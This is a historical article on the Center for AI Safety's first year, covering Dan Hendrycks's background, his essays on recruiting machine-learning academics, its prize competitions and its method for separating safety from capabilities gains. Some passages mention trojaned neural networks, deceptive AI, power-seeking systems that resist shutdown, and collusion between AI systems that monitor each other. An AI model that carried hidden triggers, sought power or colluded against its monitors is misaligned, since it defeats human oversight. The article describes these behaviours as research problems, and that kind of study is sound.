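# The Center for AI Safety's first year under Dan Hendrycks, 2022–2023

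## The organization, its founder and AI safety research before 2022

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the risks of artificial intelligence and tries to get more people to do such research. Dan Hendrycks, who was then finishing a doctorate in computer science at UC Berkeley, and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022. Most people who have heard of the center know it for the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that it published in May 2023, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies. Before that, it spent a year addressing a much narrower audience, academics in machine learning, which is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The center tried to get more of these academics to work on safety through essays, a course, prize competitions, conference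 events and free computing.

### Founding and staff

The Center for AI Safety (2025) states in its website's terms of use that its legal name is Center for AI Safety, Inc and that it is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the US tax category for charities. Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc* and Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* both reproduce the center's 2022 tax return, and both give a founding date of April 2022 and a staff of five. Because they copy the same form, their agreement rules out little beyond typing errors, but a tax return is strong evidence of a founding date.

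Only the officers and directors are listed by name. Hendrycks, the president, worked forty hours a week and earned $119,465. Zhang, the treasurer, and Rune Kvist, a director, each worked five hours a week without pay. Wages for everyone else came to $237,128. According to Intellispect, the center received about $6.7 million in donations that year and spent $816,760. It had a small staff, a rented office and a good deal of money left over.

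In a 2022 jobs thread, the Center for AI Safety advertised for a project manager, an operations manager, a research engineer and a chief of staff, with Zhang as the contact. Only one of the four was a research job, which fits an organization that would spend much of its first year on teaching and events. The notice described the mission as to "promote safety and x-risk in the broader ML community", presumably meaning awareness of x-risk. X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The tax return describes the mission as reducing "societal-scale risks", a phrase the center still uses. According to Cause IQ, the tax authority received that return in November 2023, so the center may have adopted the milder wording a year after it was founded.

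The center already existed in May 2022, when Hendrycks was still introducing himself as a final-year doctoral student. He received the degree later that year, but TIME's 2023 profile, *Dan Hendrycks*, places the center's founding after his doctorate.

Two projects that the Center for AI Safety now lists as its own began before the center started in April 2022. The first is a research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* lists the paper among the center's research and dates it 28 September 2021. The paper's four authors gave their affiliations as UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. The second is the ML Safety Newsletter, which Hendrycks also started in autumn 2021 and which Center for AI Safety's *Field Building* now lists among the center's projects. "ML safety" is Hendrycks's name for safety research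 done with the experiments, benchmarks and papers of ordinary machine learning. He had settled on both the program and its name before the center existed.

### Hendrycks before the center

Hendrycks grew up in an evangelical household in Marshfield, Missouri. He earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Chicago in 2018 and then went to Berkeley, where Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt supervised his doctorate. Steinhardt also co-wrote the agenda.

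In an autobiographical note from the spring of 2022, Hendrycks traced his motivation to a book he read in high school, *The Limits of Morality* by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, which argues against the belief that morality requires only modest sacrifices. In college he considered a career in proprietary trading so that he could give away his earnings. An acquaintance, Bastian Stern, advised him to go into AI instead to reduce existential risk. Hendrycks has also named Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an influence.

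The plan to get rich and donate is called "earning to give". It comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. Some of them concluded that the answer was to prevent human extinction, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Hendrycks wrote his short note years after the events, for sympathetic readers, so it may make his path seem neater than it was. If the note is roughly right, he chose machine learning for the sake of safety, rather than becoming worried after he was already a researcher in the field.

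His first paper nevertheless had nothing to do with safety. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he recalled that he wanted to finish one ordinary paper first to show he could learn the basics, and that he came up with the idea in the first week of his first internship. He wrote it up in 2016 with Kevin Gimpel.

The paper concerns a small component of neural networks, the systems of many simple connected units behind most modern AI. Each unit adds up its inputs and applies an "activation function" to the total before passing the result on. A common choice at the time was the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

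$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathbf{1}[x > 0]$$

Here the second factor is a switch, equal to 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise. One way to see the point of it, as Hendrycks explained in the interview, is to imagine a unit that looks for whiskers in a photograph. A strongly positive total suggests that there is a whisker. A negative total could come from a plane or a chair or nearly anything else, so the network loses little by throwing it away. The trouble is the abruptness of the switch, which puts a sharp corner in the graph at zero. Hendrycks suspected that a smooth version would do better, and he replaced the switch with Φ(x), the probability that a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve) falls below x:

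$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x \cdot \Phi(x)$$

The GELU turns an input of 1 into about 0.84 and an input of −1 into about −0.16, where the ReLU gives 1 and 0. Far from zero, the two functions are almost the same. In *ML Safety*, a talk notice from soon after his doctorate, Hendrycks described the GELU as the most-used activation in leading models, including BERT and GPT. He doesn't claim to know why it works. He thinks it spread because it performed better, and that explanations of such things in deep learning are mostly unavailable.

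The GELU advanced capabilities, the field's term for how well an AI system performs tasks in general, whether or not it is safe. Hendrycks began his research with a week of deliberate work on capabilities, though he would soon ask safety researchers to take great care not to advance them by accident.

After that he worked mainly on methods and tests for telling when a model fails or misbehaves, along with a couple of tests of a more general kind. Several of these are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test problems with a score, which researchers use to compare methods. The best known of his contributions up to 2021, all of them with co-authors, are these:

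- The baseline for out-of-distribution detection (2016) takes the probability that a classifier attaches to its own top answer and treats a low value as a sign that the answer is wrong or that the input is unlike the training data.
- Outlier Exposure (2018) trains a model on a collection of irrelevant examples, so that it learns to be unsure when something unfamiliar turns up.
- ImageNet-C (2019) measures how much accuracy an image classifier loses when noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions spoil the pictures.
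- MMLU (2020) tests the knowledge of language models with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- MATH (2021) measures whether a model can reach the right final answer to problems from mathematics competitions.
- Jiminy Cricket (2021) puts AI agents into text adventure games and records whether they do harmful things in pursuit of a high score.

The Singapore Conference on AI's biographical page, *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, lists ImageNet-C, MMLU and MATH as his benchmarks. The last two are slightly odd work for a safety researcher because they measure general capabilities, and a higher score on either is no evidence that a model is safe. A fair defense is that society should know how fast AI systems are improving, but a good benchmark also gives developers something to aim at. Hendrycks understood that effect very well, and much of his later plan for safety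 research depended on it.

### How academic machine learning works

Machine learning researchers publish their results mainly at conferences, whereas most sciences rely on journals. The main general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each held once a year, and others cover particular subjects. In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author used citations to estimate the size of these subjects, and computer vision was by far the largest. The largest conference on language processing, ACL, drew about a fifth as many citations as CVPR, its counterpart in vision. The leading robotics conference drew slightly more than half as many as ACL. These figures describe the field just before ChatGPT and would surprise a newcomer in late 2026.

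Authors submit a finished paper, usually about eight or nine pages, by a fixed deadline. A few anonymous reviewers score it, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher recommends acceptance or rejection. Because this takes months and the field moves faster, most authors also post the paper online as a preprint, and their colleagues have often read it before the conference decides.

Acceptance decisions are rather noisy. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS split their reviewing committee in two and gave a tenth of the submissions to both halves. Of the papers that one half accepted, the other half rejected 57 percent. If the committees had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5 percent, that year's rejection rate. The reviewers did better than chance, but by less than the prestige of an acceptance might suggest. A later analysis of ICLR 2020 found only a very weak relation between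 reviewers' scores and papers' later citations, after controlling for acceptance.

Benchmarks give researchers a more consistent measure of their work than reviewers do. The classic example is ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Other researchers can check whether a method classifies more of the test photographs correctly than the previous best method did. Most people who compete on ImageNet use it because methods that do well on it have tended to do well on many other tasks, not because they care about telling dog breeds apart. Improving the score on a widely recognized benchmark is also a relatively safe way for doctoral students to get the publications they need, but they can't do this with a concern that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

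The conferences also host workshops, which are usually day-long meetings on a single theme, with their own speakers and lighter reviewing. A paper that appears only at a workshop does little for its author's career and seldom has much influence. But a workshop can bring together people with a common interest and show everyone else at the conference that the interest exists. Workshops are also cheap to organize, which made them an obvious choice for a new nonprofit with five employees.

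### Who worked on AI safety around 2021

The people who worked on "AI safety" with existential risk in mind were a small community. Effective altruism connected much of it. The movement's foundations funded research, and a large part of the discussion took place on its online forums. Open Philanthropy, the biggest of these funders, supported Hendrycks with a fellowship during his doctorate. Some of the community's older work, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was mathematical or philosophical and dealt with hypothetical future systems. It rarely appeared at the big machine learning conferences.

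A second group of safety researchers worked inside AI companies. OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams, and in 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose. These researchers ran experiments on real neural networks. Hendrycks approved of this, but he thought much of their work was hard to separate from making the models more capable. A few groups worked at universities, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Steinhardt's students at Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed.

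Many of the thousands of other academics who attended the conferences worked on safety, studying how to fool image classifiers or how to make models easier to interpret. Hendrycks's own early papers had appeared at the usual conferences as ordinary work on reliability. But these academics mostly did not discuss extinction. When Hendrycks and a co-author later revisited the agenda's topics for readers already concerned about existential risk, they explained that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion" of that risk. Hendrycks and his colleagues had accordingly written in the paper's abstract about high-stakes settings and the challenges that large models bring, without using the word "extinction".

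That estimate of academics' patience comes from the other side, and no survey supports it. A less flattering view of the same gap appears in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which argued that tying AI safety closely to existential risk may shut out researchers who are committed to safety for other reasons, and may leave the public thinking that the subject is only about existential risk. On this view, some of the academics to be won over had been doing safety work all along under other names. The same people can fit both descriptions, and the center's early program needed people who did. It relied on academics who had relevant skills but had not yet connected those skills with existential risk.

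Soon after the center was founded, in May and June 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author published a series of essays on why safety research needed mainstream machine learning and how to keep such research from merely improving capabilities. The center followed with a course and a summer program for students, ML Safety Scholars. In the autumn it ran prize competitions, including one on detecting trojans, which are behaviors planted in a neural network that stay hidden until a particular input triggers them. It then held a workshop and a social at NeurIPS. The center also launched a fellowship for philosophers, a dozen of whom spent seven months of 2023 working on AI safety. In February 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), it opened a computing cluster that safety researchers could use for free. It released the extinction statement in May and published its own estimates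 of what its programs had achieved in July.

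## May 2022: the argument for recruiting mainstream machine learning academics

In May 2022 Hendrycks began a series of essays called "Pragmatic AI Safety" with Thomas Woodside, a third-year Yale undergraduate on leave to work with him. In the first three essays they tried to convince the existing safety community, which already worried about existential risk, to bring ordinary machine learning academics into safety research. They could be much franker about their purpose with these readers than Hendrycks and his co-authors had been in the agenda.

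Some months earlier, Hendrycks had added a long comment when issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of safety research, covered the agenda. He wrote that the agenda's problems would take thousands of researchers and that over one third of the machine learning research community should work on safety. He later counted the safety-related papers at NeurIPS 2021 by hand and put them at about 2 percent of the total, so he was asking for roughly a seventeenfold increase. He did not explain how he arrived at one third, and it reads more like an ambition than an estimate of how many people the problems require.

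Between the comment and the essays, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Making AI safe will take a great many small improvements, and the few people who already work on existential risk can't supply them all.
2. Most people with the right skills are in mainstream machine learning, and talk of existential risk tends to put them off.
3. The same people will work hard on a well-defined problem with a metric, especially if success brings publications and prestige.
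4. People who care about safety should therefore turn their concerns into problems of that form, and pay for the workshops, prizes and grants that make the problems worth a researcher's time.
5. The new problems should leave general capabilities alone, because otherwise thousands of recruits would speed up the very technology they were supposed to make safe.

Hendrycks wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that incremental gains would not come from "just a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions". He also expected a larger field to make safety methods cheaper, which would make developers more likely to adopt them. He and Woodside didn't want the existing groups to stop their work, but they complained that researchers doing the older, theoretical work were still trying to orient themselves, so a newcomer could not simply pick up a problem and start.

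### Why a metric matters so much

Most of the evidence for the third step is in the second essay, a guide to machine learning for outsiders. A good metric lets researchers compare very different methods, notice improvements too small to see otherwise, and avoid arguing about who did better. Hendrycks and Woodside distrusted metrics that rely on human judges, because judges are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and using them often requires approval from a university ethics board. They concluded that the first job on any new problem is to define a good metric for it.

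The metric usually applies to a simplified version of the problem, which Hendrycks and Woodside called a microcosm. Wind tunnel tests, for example, can help someone design a faster racing bicycle even though they don't reproduce a race. Some researchers had studied safety in gridworlds, toy environments in which a program moves around a board of squares, but Hendrycks and Woodside thought some of these left out too much to be informative.

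They backed this up with charts of benchmark scores over time. The error rate on ImageNet fell in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Language models got steadily better at predicting the next word in a standard collection of text. In object detection, which requires finding things in a picture as well as naming them, they found that deep learning had mostly continued an existing trend. Progress then stalled from 2017 until 2021.

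These charts show that benchmarks and steady progress often occur together. They are weaker evidence that benchmarks cause progress, since people tend to build benchmarks for problems on which they already expect progress. The chart on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it, also fits the argument fairly poorly. Academics had worked on this problem for years with clear metrics, but progress had been slow, according to the essay. A metric can apparently draw researchers to a safety problem without making the problem much easier to solve.

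Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that deep learning is mainly engineering, in which people build things first and explain them later, if at all. They gave the example of computer vision in the 1980s, which many extremely smart people treated as applied mathematics, using geometry and control theory, and did not solve. Someone who wants a robot to deliver the mail, they wrote, should not start with differential geometry. If safety is the same kind of problem, the people to recruit are those who run a lot of experiments and have good instincts about what to try next, as successful machine learning academics do. But safety may not be the same kind of problem, because a method that works in most experiments may be good enough for recognizing photographs and still be far too unreliable for a system that could do irreversible harm.

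### What survives when the methods change

New methods in machine learning tend to make old ones obsolete. Hendrycks and Woodside called such changes tsunamis, and gave as an example the language model BERT, which in their view made nearly all earlier language-processing techniques irrelevant. They asked what someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could usefully have done. Almost any technique this person invented would have been useless by 2022. But datasets and research communities can outlast a change of method. If more people had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been more professors in the subject by 2022, training students.

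This is a good argument for field-building, partly because it holds even if the recruits' first papers are worthless. It assumes that the recruits stay useful, though, and the same essay contains evidence against that. Many leading researchers failed to switch to deep learning, and some universities fell behind because they had hired for the older skills. In the comments, a reader who had left academia for industry raised a related worry that established professors can hold back a new approach for years by rejecting its papers and grant applications.

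Hendrycks and Woodside thought large models might next transform reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and make existing work on it obsolete. They advised safety researchers to prefer other kinds of deep learning, where work looked less likely to become obsolete. Companies have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training large language models, so the guess that large models would transform it has held up well.

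The essay's citation figures are harder to reconcile with a call for thousands of recruits. Of the 5,155 papers that appeared at twelve leading conferences in 2016, the top 1 percent received 52.7 percent of the citations and the bottom half received 2.8 percent. One paper, which introduced a training method called Adam, received 11.6 percent. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that most researchers have essentially no impact, which makes it unclear why anyone would want to recruit a third of the field.

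They don't answer this directly, but a possible reply is that nobody can reliably pick the best researchers in advance, so a large intake is a way of getting the few who matter. Among people who published their first leading paper in 2015, the correlation between citations in the next two years and in the three years after that was 0.55, so early citations help predict later ones but leave much of the variation unexplained. Citations also measure influence on other academics, so a modest paper that fixes one flaw in a deployed system could be worth more than its count suggests. Even so, if the citation figures are any guide, who is recruited matters far more than how many, and a target stated as a share of the field doesn't account for this.

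### AI development as a complex system

In the third essay, a complex system is one with many interacting parts whose joint behavior is hard to predict from the individual parts. Power grids, financial markets and brains are standard examples. Hendrycks and Woodside added neural networks, the companies that run them and the research community.

Hendrycks and Woodside took most of their lessons from safety engineering. Investigators once explained an accident as a chain of events with a root cause at the start. In many industries they now look for contributing factors, such as pressure to deliver quickly, a small safety budget, or so many false alarms that staff stop listening. Hendrycks and Woodside relied here on Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised several industries on dangerous technologies. She considers safety culture, the general attitude to safety in an organization or field,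 the most important factor to fix.

This gave Hendrycks and Woodside a reply when people asked, as they often did, how a project would directly reduce existential risk. There may be no short answer for a workshop or a prize. Hendrycks and Woodside compared such projects to economic growth, which clearly lowers child mortality even though nobody can say which children it saved. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because economists have data from many countries over many years. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that nobody can run a controlled trial on the causes of an existential catastrophe, since nobody could make observations after one. They proposed relying instead on factors that had made other dangerous technologies safer.

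They also argued that the factors multiply. If S stands for overall safety and each x for the state of one factor, the picture is something like

$$S = x_1 \cdot x_2 \cdots x_n$$

Suppose there are only two factors, technical methods and safety culture, and ten units of effort to divide between them. If the factors multiply, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, a lopsided one gives 9 × 1 = 9, and putting everything into one factor gives zero. If they add, it is best to put everything into the factor with the highest return. Much of the case for a broad program depends on whether the factors are closer to multiplying or adding, and Hendrycks and Woodside presented multiplication as a reasonable expectation, without measurements. Their historical example was the safety community's earlier concentration on reinforcement learning, which had left few people working on the rest of deep learning just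 as it took off.

Hendrycks and Woodside advised making safety research attractive to prominent academics, which would take more than money. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, all still held university positions in 2022, although industry would gladly have paid for more of their time. Such people choose problems that interest them, and Hendrycks and Woodside thought they would ignore complaints from anyone who had contributed little to the field. The two recommended that safety advocates keep a high "contribution to complaint ratio".

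Some readers were unconvinced by the appeal to complex systems. One pointed out that breaking a system into parts can work even when the parts interact in complicated ways, as when epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. Another asked who would enforce a safety culture among companies and countries that are racing each other. The same reader noted that engineers in other industries learn from accidents, while an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. This last objection is serious for any method that relies on trial and error, and the best answer is probably that smaller AI failures will come first and teach us something. Hendrycks kept to his view and made the same case at greater length in *Complex Systems*, a chapter of his textbook on AI safety (Hendrycks, 2024). In its *Conclusion*, he called AI safety a "wicked problem" that, unlike a mathematical puzzle, nobody can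 solve once and for all.

### Would the recruits work on the right things?

An academic who takes up safety to get publications may choose whatever is easiest to publish, and the second essay gives good reason for this worry. Hendrycks and Woodside described researchers who report a record score on one measure without mentioning a decline on another, or who publish results on an easier dataset and leave out the harder one on which the method did badly. Even at leading universities, the median doctoral student leads only two papers at top conferences in five or six years, so a student can't risk spending three years on a problem that may have no solution.

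The reply is that these incentives are the reason to write good benchmarks. If the publishable problem is also an important one, the student's motives hardly matter. It is also unclear whether people do better without metrics. One critic of the existential-risk community complained that its researchers gained status by inventing terminology and using impressive mathematics that supported no useful claim. But the plan depends heavily on the few people who design the benchmarks, and a poorly chosen benchmark could lead many students to work on the wrong problems. Hendrycks and Woodside partly recognized this danger, warning that research with only an indirect link to existential risk could drift away from it. They wanted researchers and funders who cared about that risk to keep checking that the work remained relevant.

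The meaning of "safety" can also drift. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the share of accepted papers on safety rose more than twenty-five-fold between 2019 and 2026. It was 0.7 percent in 2021 and 8.3 percent across the two of these conferences that had taken place in 2026, still far below one third. Most of the growth came after ChatGPT had given researchers many other reasons to study the behavior of language models, so Hendrycks's recruiting can't account for much of it.

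The amount of safety research depends on what one counts. The study found 31 safety papers at all three conferences in 2021. NeurIPS alone accepted more than two thousand papers that year, so Hendrycks's figure of 2 percent comes to over forty. Both counts are presumably honest, which suggests that people can easily disagree by a factor of two or more about what to label as safety research. The largest topic in the study is interpretability, or trying to understand what goes on inside a model, followed by training models to behave as intended. Companies also use such training to make chatbots pleasant to use, so someone who hoped for more work on catastrophic risks might reasonably count only part of it.

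One reader in the safety community suggested judging research by its technical content and ignoring the motives behind it, since some work by people with no interest in existential risk is more relevant to it than work by people preoccupied with it. That seems right for an individual paper, but it is less helpful for steering a field, because researchers' motives affect what they do next.

Many safety researchers instead built a separate community with its own training, funding and self-published research, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said part of the appeal is that someone who expects AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Recruiting academics is slow, so it looks less valuable to people who expect the decisive events to come soon.

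### How much to tell academics about extinction

In the agenda, Hendrycks and his co-authors said openly that safety should be "a leading research priority", but they were much less open about the worst outcomes they had in mind. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that they had avoided the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because they didn't want to alienate readers. They had only hinted at existential risks or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". He said he would have enjoyed discussing at length how detecting unusual inputs and behavior could help against engineered microbes or deceptive AI systems. Hendrycks and Woodside spelled out the existential risks behind many of the agenda's topics in their fifth essay, where they also remarked that many academics would not have been receptive.

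Their second essay gives some reasons for thinking so. Earlier periods of exaggerated promises had made talk of AGI disreputable among academics, as with nuclear fusion. Many researchers were optimists about technology who hoped their work would do a lot of good, and few people like being told that their life's work might be dangerous. Even the word "safety" was unpopular, although its association with reliability was making it more respectable. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that this account came mainly from Hendrycks's personal experience.

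The omission was probably not dishonest in any strong sense. The problems in the agenda were real, and an academic could have good reasons to work on them without any opinion about extinction. Hendrycks also explained publicly, under his own name, what he had done. But someone who reads only the paper gets an incomplete account of why its authors chose these problems, and may feel managed on later finding the rest. That reader could then become suspicious of other safety researchers who had been entirely frank.

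This reticence also made the research harder to understand. Someone who spent about two hours on academic groups' papers and websites, trying to summarize their safety work, found the work easy to describe but its motivation hard to make out. If people inside the community had this difficulty, a new doctoral student would have had little chance of seeing which parts of a problem mattered most for existential risk. The fifth essay was one remedy, and the center itself gave up most of this reticence with its public statement of May 2023.

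### The competition for short arguments

While the essays were appearing, the center was collecting arguments about existential risk to use on the same academics. The announcement, *USD20k in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition*, offered $20,000 for short arguments that AI risk is real and important, for use with policymakers, technology executives and machine learning researchers. Entrants had until 27 May to submit paragraphs of any length or "one-liners" of at most 25 words, and they could reuse other people's words if they cited them. According to *Safety Arguments*, a copy of the rules, the organizers pictured the researchers as people who might have heard about existential risk but "were not compelled to act".

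This is slightly at odds with Hendrycks's statement a few months earlier that he would try to win academics over with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments. A possible defense is the third essay's lesson, which was to try several things at once.

One entrant began "One day Siri will be able to design bioweapons from scratch" and added that they knew a few people who shouldn't have this in their pocket. Several compared humanity to ants in the path of a construction project. A more useful entry quoted a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, in which 48 percent thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority and only 12 percent a lower one. Half of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent or more. These figures suggest that academics were more open to the subject than Hendrycks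 and Woodside assumed, although answering a survey is easier than welcoming a paper about extinction, and the respondents may have been unusually interested in the question.

One reader in the safety community objected sharply that the competition's organizers were paying for arguments that would convince people, whether or not they were the best guide to the truth, and only for one side. He granted that the project might be worth doing anyway. The moderators of one forum took the announcement off their front page, which they reserve for posts that explain rather than persuade. Other readers proposed giving half the money to good arguments against AI risk, or rewarding people who refuted arguments that entrants had posted. Another proposal was to test whether readers could accurately restate the case for concern afterward, which would measure understanding instead of agreement.

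The organizers answered that they had banned misleading arguments and would check the entries. One of them, who was open to accepting arguments on both sides, added that they wanted material for outreach and were not trying to host a debate. Fact-checking removes false claims but doesn't correct for selection, and a list of true statements that all favor one side can give a reader a distorted idea of the evidence. Machine learning researchers spend much of their working lives looking for this flaw in each other's papers, so they were perhaps the worst of the three audiences to try such a list on.

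In August the Center for AI Safety reported that it had received over 800 submissions. Twenty-nine volunteers helped choose about the best tenth, which the center's staff then reviewed and fact-checked. With around 80 winners, the average prize would have been about $250. When someone asked the organizers to rank the winning arguments by effectiveness, they said they didn't have enough data, so any testing they had done on the intended audiences had not established which arguments worked.

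At the same time, the center announced a second $20,000 prize pool for explanations that someone who had never read anything technical about AI safety could follow. It offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 each and asked for work that drew on several sources and took less than half an hour to read or watch. It also asked anyone who planned to use the winning short arguments in public to consider getting in touch first.

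## May and June 2022: judging whether research improves safety or only capabilities

Hendrycks wanted a test of whether the academics he hoped to recruit were improving safety or only making AI systems more capable. He and Woodside described one in the fourth essay of their series. In June, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, of the University of Illinois, restated it for academic readers in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). The two had already written several safety papers together.

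The test depends on the idea of a capabilities externality, a gain in general capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Woodside used "general capabilities" to mean things like reasoning, planning and prediction, not specialized uses such as climate modeling. The net effect of such gains on safety is uncertain, because a more capable system makes fewer stupid mistakes but can do more harm if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They therefore wanted safety researchers to look for improvements that don't depend on such gains.

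Suppose an image classifier should also detect pictures unlike any in its training data. Researchers often measure this as the chance that the system gives a random unusual picture a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50 percent. In the invented example below, ordinary models gain four points on this measure for every ten points of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Anomaly detection | Detection expected at that accuracy |
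|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 74% | 74% |
| Larger model | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| Original model with a new detector | 70% | 78% | 74% |
| Model with a new training method | 75% | 84% | 76% |

The larger model and the new detector get the same safety score, but the larger model does so only because it is better at recognizing pictures in general. A company that built a larger model for commercial reasons would have got the same improvement without doing any safety research. The new detector scores four points better than expected with no change in accuracy. The new training method scores eight points better than expected, but it also raises accuracy by five points, which is a capabilities externality.

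Hendrycks and Mazeika's looser standard was that research should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, as the new training method does. Their stricter standard was that it should also leave general capabilities roughly unchanged. Of the three changes, only the new detector does this while improving safety. To apply either standard, researchers have to measure the effect on both a safety metric and an ordinary measure of performance, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games.

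Real classifiers follow a similar pattern. Hendrycks and Woodside plotted ImageNet accuracy against anomaly detection and found that the two tend to rise together. But when they extended the trend to perfect accuracy, the detection score was only about 88 percent. If the trend holds that far, making classifiers more accurate will not be enough to solve anomaly detection.

Some safety goals are much harder to separate from capabilities. One is getting a language model to do what people want by training it on their choices between possible answers. People prefer smarter models, so this training also rewards general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested modeling more lasting values instead, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. They also divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents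 as true). They counted accuracy as a capability and advised safety researchers to work on the other two.

### Looking for research with a very large effect

Plenty of useless research has no capabilities externalities, so passing the test doesn't show that a project is worth doing. Hendrycks and Woodside spent much of the fourth essay on how to find projects with a small chance of a very large effect. They thought a researcher's success depends on factors that multiply, and listed eight, including time, drive, taste, collaborators and computing power. Someone 20 percent better than a colleague on all eight would then accomplish about 4.3 times as much (1.2 to the eighth power). Early success also attracts further opportunities. They thought the best problems lie between areas that are already orderly and areas too confused for anyone to make progress. Designing the first good metric for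 a problem is a typical example.

Most of this is advice for ambitious researchers in any field. The parts specific to safety are mainly about timing. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted simple, well-tested safety methods to be available before a crisis, because leaders in a crisis tend to use whatever ideas already exist. They also cited a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. That report dates from 1984 and is about acquiring aircraft, so the figure is at best a loose guide to AI.

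They also criticized what they called asymptotic reasoning, in which someone imagines an all-powerful AI and dismisses any safety measure it could defeat. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had compared rules for AI to tax law, where clever companies always find loopholes. Hendrycks and Woodside answered that tax law relies on precise rules, whereas judges also apply vaguer standards such as "reasonable" and "good faith", which neural networks can learn. An AI system acting as the judge would need to keep up with the system it judges, so the gap between the two matters more than either one's capability. They acknowledged that this approach fails if one system is far more intelligent than all the others, and that collusion between systems is a serious concern. People who reason asymptotically tend to worry about those cases, so the reply probably didn't reassure many of them.

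### Rating the open problems

In the fifth essay, "Open Problems in AI X-Risk", Hendrycks and Woodside applied the test to twelve areas of research. They gave each area one to three dots for importance (how much risk substantial progress would remove), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how likely additional work is to produce results). They also discussed how progress in general capabilities would affect each problem, and how progress on the problem would affect general capabilities.

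Power-averseness, the aim of building AI that avoids gaining more power than it needs, received three dots for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. The concern is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system might seek it even if nobody intended it to. A system with little power would be easier to shut down and correct. Only a handful of people were working on the problem in 2022, so many easy first steps remained, such as penalizing a system for acquiring power or having another model predict how much power a task requires. Tractability received only two dots because research on systems that make long sequences of decisions was less developed than other parts of machine learning.

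Hendrycks and Woodside expected general progress to make this problem worse, because more capable systems would have more success at seeking power. They saw little danger that work on the problem would also advance capabilities, since a system that avoids power has fewer options and is somewhat less capable by default. But this also makes the method hard to get adopted. They noted that few militaries would want a weapon that limits its own power, at least without international agreement. Critics also doubt that any training could keep systems from seeking power when power is so useful.

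Hendrycks and Mazeika, who used the same ratings, advised researchers to consider the product of the three factors. Treating the dots as numbers, which is cruder than they intended, gives power-averseness a score of 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, as high as any area on the list. Transparency, now usually called interpretability and the largest safety topic at the main conferences, scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 and comes last. The rating was low partly because Hendrycks and Woodside thought the area already had plenty of money and people. They also thought it had repeatedly missed its goals.

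The ratings are rough, and Hendrycks and Mazeika expected them to change as research continued. They gave cooperative AI the top rating for neglectedness, but a reader pointed out that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. Whether the area is neglected depends on how many of those papers help with existential risk, and the essay doesn't provide a way to count them.

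### A questionnaire for authors

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* discusses extinction more openly than the 2021 agenda, and Hendrycks hoped it would help normalize the subject in mainstream machine learning. It starts with concepts from safety engineering, then covers ways to influence AI systems that don't exist yet, such as making safety features cheaper, and ends with the balance between safety and capabilities. An appendix contains the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire researchers can fill in and attach to a paper.

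The sheet has fifteen questions. Eight are about a project's long-term effect on safety, six are about its effect on capabilities, and the last invites any other comments. Some require a written answer, while others have a box to tick if a possible weakness applies. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five sheets as examples. One is for "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", a well-known paper whose authors trained image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them. In brief, the answers were these:

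| Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How the work reduces existential risk | An AI system may exploit any flaw in the objective it receives, and similar training could make objectives harder to exploit |
| Indirect effects | It gives researchers a metric and helps protect monitoring tools from attack |
| What is at stake | A system with power over many lives could score well on its objective without doing what people want |
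| Weaknesses ticked | A practical system may never do much better than humans at the task, and the method has a cost in performance |
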